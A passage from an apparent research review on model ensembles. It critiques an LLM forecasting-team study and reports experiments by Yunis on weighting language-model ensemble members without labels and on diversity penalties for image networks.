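Aitchison and colleagues chose the best of 101 possible teams on the same 113 questions they used to report its score, which probably exaggerates the benefit, and they give no confidence intervals. They also allowed at most three forecasts from any one model, so the best five-forecast team had to mix models. Its score can't show that mixing beats using the best model five times. The test with continuous weights did allow a single model to take all the weight, and it still favored a mixture.

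Every question had a settled answer by the time of scoring, although nobody could know it when the forecasts were due. The five models' scores were also within a few points of one another, so a weak member was much less likely to drag down the average than in Kim's study. I think this and the use of probabilities instead of votes explain much of the difference between the two studies. Neither study tested models that had learned different goals from the same underspecified data.

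### Weighting members without labels

If some members are better than others on particular inputs, a system might be able to give them more weight there without using labels. Yunis tested this with small language models that predict the next word, training them on simple children's stories and testing them on articles from Simple English Wikipedia. For each word, one method weighted each member by how uncertain its prediction was, and another by how far its prediction differed from the ensemble's. The scores below are cross-entropy, so lower is better.

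| Weights | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Equal | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| Based on uncertainty | 7.69 ± 0.03 |
| Based on disagreement | 7.67 ± 0.02 |

The differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Yunis suggests that the weighting methods couldn't tell whether a differing prediction was right or wrong. A developer with two rival hypotheses and no labels faces the same problem. This test had a definite correct answer, the word that came next in the text, but the weighting methods had no access to it.

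Labels don't guarantee an improvement either, since HyRe used them and didn't beat equal weights on four of the WILDS data sets. But another experiment by Yunis shows that labels can make diversity useful. Yunis trained ten image networks on small versions of ImageNet pictures and penalized each new network for representing the pictures the way earlier networks did. Yunis then used labels from a different image task to train a simple classifier on the networks' internal features. The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy, compared with 29.8% when the ten networks differed only in their random starts.

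A similar penalty did not help the language models, whose predictions Yunis averaged with equal weights. The image classifier could use its labels to learn which of the new features mattered, but the equal average had no such information. The penalty may also have failed to help because it changed the language models' internal representations but left their predictions much the same, so the average had little new to combine.
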